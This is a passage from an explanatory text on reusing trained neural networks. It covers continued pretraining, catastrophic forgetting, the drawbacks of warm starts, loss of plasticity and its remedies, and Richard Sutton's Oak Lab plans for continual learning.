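A base model is a network that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained for a particular use, such as answering questions. Many developers now take another organisation's base model and continue its pretraining on text in their own language. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic AI systems, explains that its developers began with Google's Gemma 3, which has 27 billion weights. They estimated that pretraining a competitive model of that size from scratch would take 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, far more computation than they could manage. Continuing Gemma 3's pretraining for 100 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% to 16% of that.

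*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compared the two approaches using models with 1.1 billion weights and the same architecture. A model trained from random weights on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese scored 11.7 on a set of Portuguese tests. Another, which started from the mostly English model TinyLlama, scored 27.1 after further training on about half as much Portuguese. But TinyLlama had already been trained on a trillion tokens, so the second model had used much more computation in total. The comparison shows how much a developer can gain by reusing computation someone else has already done, but it doesn't show that training on English first is a more efficient way to learn Portuguese.

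Large companies reuse their own models too. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Three months later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, and the score on one test with very long documents stayed at 26.3%. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the training behind these changes, so the scores don't show how much computation reuse saved.

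Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists a family of models based on Gemini 3 Pro, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. "Based on" may mean different things for different models, since a developer can fine-tune an existing model or use its outputs to train a smaller one.

Google doesn't say why it trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch, but the limits of reuse may explain it. A developer who wants a different architecture can't simply fine-tune the old weights. Changing how the model divides text into tokens is also awkward, because part of the old network has learned to work with the old tokens. And as with OpenAI Five, a network that has been changed many times may end up weaker than a new one.

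Even a model with random initial weights can build on earlier models. According to Google's summary, the company used Gemini 3 models to produce artificial training data and may also use its internal models for this. Training a model on text written by another can transfer some of the other model's abilities, much as distillation does. The new model also benefits from code, selected data and engineering experience carried over from its predecessors.

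### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns something new can rapidly lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The old and new skills depend on many of the same weights, and a gradient calculated only from new examples doesn't reflect the network's errors on old ones.

Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. It must now learn to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new example alone raises the first weight to 3, and the network then outputs 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the correct output for both examples. But the second input is 0 in the new example, so the derivative for the second weight is 0 and training never changes that weight.

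In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated forgetting in a neural network. They taught it the 17 single-digit additions that involve 1, such as 1 + 6, and then the additions that involve 2. It learned the second set easily but could no longer answer the first.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight example, alternating between the questions would lead training to the weights that give the right answers to both. Replay requires the old data and extra computation to train on it again. Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Engineers can also keep the old weights fixed and train only added ones.

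In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and tested whether it could still answer general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they fine-tuned all the weights, and by 71% when they trained a small set of added weights. They then tried a model with a large internal memory, where each input uses only a few entries. When they changed only the entries that the new facts used far more than ordinary text did, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

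Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models forgot less of what they had already learned when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning than when they trained on worked examples, even when they performed equally well on the new task. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own answers, which tends to keep it closer to what it already does.

*TFGN* (2026) tests a method for continuing pretraining on one subject after another, with a billion tokens in each phase. The method does not replay old data or give the network a label for the current subject. In one version, the researchers attach extra weights to a pretrained network and train both on the first subject. They then freeze the original weights and train only part of the addition. According to the paper's title, this avoids catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the original weights protects what they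 contain, but all later learning has to fit into the added part.

Some developers have continued pretraining for much longer. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that trained on another trillion tokens to improve its knowledge of Singapore and the languages of Southeast Asia. The developers report clear gains on those subjects and no important loss of general ability. They averaged the weights of several copies from late in training in different ways, then tested the results to choose the final version. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a similar project with two Nvidia models, in which the developers included mathematics, code and reasoning in the new training data to preserve those abilities. Both projects are evidence that a large model can learn much more without starting again. But each had a planned mixture of data and a definite end, which is much easier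 than learning indefinitely from unplanned data.

### When a warm start makes a network worse

Training an existing network further can also give worse results than starting over, even when all the old data is still available. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a set of labelled pictures in half. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. They trained a second network from random weights on both halves from the beginning. Both eventually learned their training pictures equally well, but the first did worse on new pictures.

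| Pictures | Correct after a fresh start | Correct after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

These figures are for an 18-layer network trained with Adam, a common optimiser. Even a few passes through the first half of the data reduced later accuracy. The gap grew when pictures arrived 1,000 at a time and the network continued from its previous weights each time.

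Ash and Adams traced part of the problem to the size of the gradients. After the first round, the network classifies the familiar pictures confidently, so they produce small gradients, while the new pictures produce much larger ones. A fresh network has no such imbalance. They also found training settings that removed the accuracy gap, but the networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also had little in common with their starting weights, so the networks seemed to have lost the head start.

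Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes the old weights before each new round:

new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number,

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple network, shrinking all the weights reduces the network's confidence without changing which answer it prefers. Suppose it gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 2, which the usual conversion turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the network has three layers, multiplying every weight by 0.8 multiplies the scores by 0.8^3, or about one half. The probability of "cat" falls to about 73%. The familiar pictures then produce larger gradients, closer in size to those from new pictures, and the network still learns faster than one with random weights. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes the method as an improvement on retraining from scratch when data arrives in batches.

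Ash and Adams reconcile this result with the success of pretrained language models by pointing out that the two apply to different situations. They studied cases with plenty of labelled data and enough computation to train on all of it again. A pretrained model is most useful to a developer who has little data for the new task or can't repeat the original training. A developer with all the data and enough computation may still get a better model by starting from scratch.

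### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity makes a network worse at learning anything new, whereas forgetting affects what it already knows. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested for loss of plasticity with a long series of equally hard tasks. From ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they chose 1,000 kinds of object, which form about half a million pairs. In each task, the network had to learn to distinguish one pair, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 pictures, tested it on 200 others and moved on to the next pair.

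The networks classified up to 88% of test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, most did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse than that. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks had become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues saw this pattern with many architectures and settings.

Reusing earlier learning can help for a while and then become a handicap. In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, and kept training on the earlier ones. At first it did better than networks that started again with random weights each time. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

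The effect was more severe in a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. With constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt.

Many of the networks' units had stopped contributing. A common type of unit outputs zero if the sum of its weighted inputs is below zero. If changes to the weights push that sum below zero for every example, the unit always outputs zero, its derivatives are all zero, and gradient training can't make it active again. Other units came to respond much like one another, which left the network with less variety to build on. The weights also tended to grow, so later changes of the same size made less difference.

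Dohare and colleagues developed a remedy called continual backpropagation. It adds a small replacement procedure to ordinary training:

1. The network makes a prediction, and backpropagation adjusts the weights as usual.
2. The program updates a usefulness score for each unit, which is a running average of the strength of its signal multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. From time to time, it selects the least useful unit among those that have existed for long enough.
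4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the replacement does not disturb the network's behaviour.

Setting a new unit's outgoing weights to 0 serves the same purpose here as in OpenAI's surgery. It also gives the unit a usefulness score of 0, so the program has to protect the unit from replacement while it learns. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, that protection lasted 1,000 updates. The program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

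In that experiment, continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity, while shrink and perturb only reduced it. Continual backpropagation also did best on the ImageNet pairs and kept working over 5,000 tasks. A penalty on large weights helped too. With the walking robot, that penalty alone prevented much of the loss, but combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation worked better overall. Some popular techniques, including Adam, made the loss worse.

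Dohare and colleagues describe their procedure as variation and selection among units, combined with gradient learning. It resembles a small evolutionary process within a single network, except that the network keeps most of what it has learned each time units are replaced. Random variation is useful even when gradients are available, because gradients can't recover a unit that no longer affects the error.

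*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes a search for networks that don't need such repairs. It presents theoretical and experimental evidence that networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity. But these networks can represent only simple relationships, so the researchers look for nonlinear ones that learn in a similar way.

It is unclear how much loss of plasticity affects large language models. Dohare and colleagues did not test any, because a systematic study would require many training runs that each cost millions of dollars. They also note that the problem may not appear when there are only a few tasks. A developer who continues a model's pretraining once or twice may never encounter it. OpenAI Five's early plateau could be an example of loss of plasticity, but Berner and colleagues did not establish the plateau's cause.

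### Oak Lab

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the *Nature* paper and co-founder of Oak Lab in Toronto, wants to build systems that never stop learning. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that owners of future robots would copy one that already knew a great deal and let each copy learn from there, instead of spending huge sums on retraining from internet text.

Sutton's plan depends on a head start as much as Karpathy's does, but they disagree about where it should come from. In Sutton's view, whatever a system learns becomes its prior knowledge for the next stage. He criticizes language models because their weights stay fixed while people use them. A model can keep notes about a user or respond to its prompt, but neither changes its weights.

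Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any mind within it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Every system therefore has to rely on approximations, and it has to keep learning because the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. A delivery robot that moves to a new city, for example, may need detailed knowledge of streets that its designers had no reason to include. This is a good argument for some learning after release, but it doesn't show that all the weights have to change, since the robot could store a map without changing its network.

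Sutton's proposed design is called OaK. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from Amii, the Alberta research institute where he works, lists three special features: every part of the system keeps learning, each weight has its own learned step size, and the system continually creates new abstractions. For example, a robot might notice that door handles matter, practise opening doors as a goal of its own, and then use "open the door" as a single step in longer plans. Sutton says that parts of the design still need a reliable method of continual deep learning, and that he has many ideas but no specific proposal for how the system should generate new features.

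Sutton has called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He also told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments support the narrower claim that fairly small networks can keep their ability to learn. The ImageNet test measured performance only on the current task, and the experiment with 100 kinds of object kept training on the old ones, so neither tested whether a network remembers what it no longer practises.

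Oak Lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. One learning step that uses every weight would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP. Current AI chips perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 20 watts would allow about three such steps a second, not counting the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory. To learn in real time on that power, the system would need far more efficient hardware or a way to use only a small part of its network at each moment.
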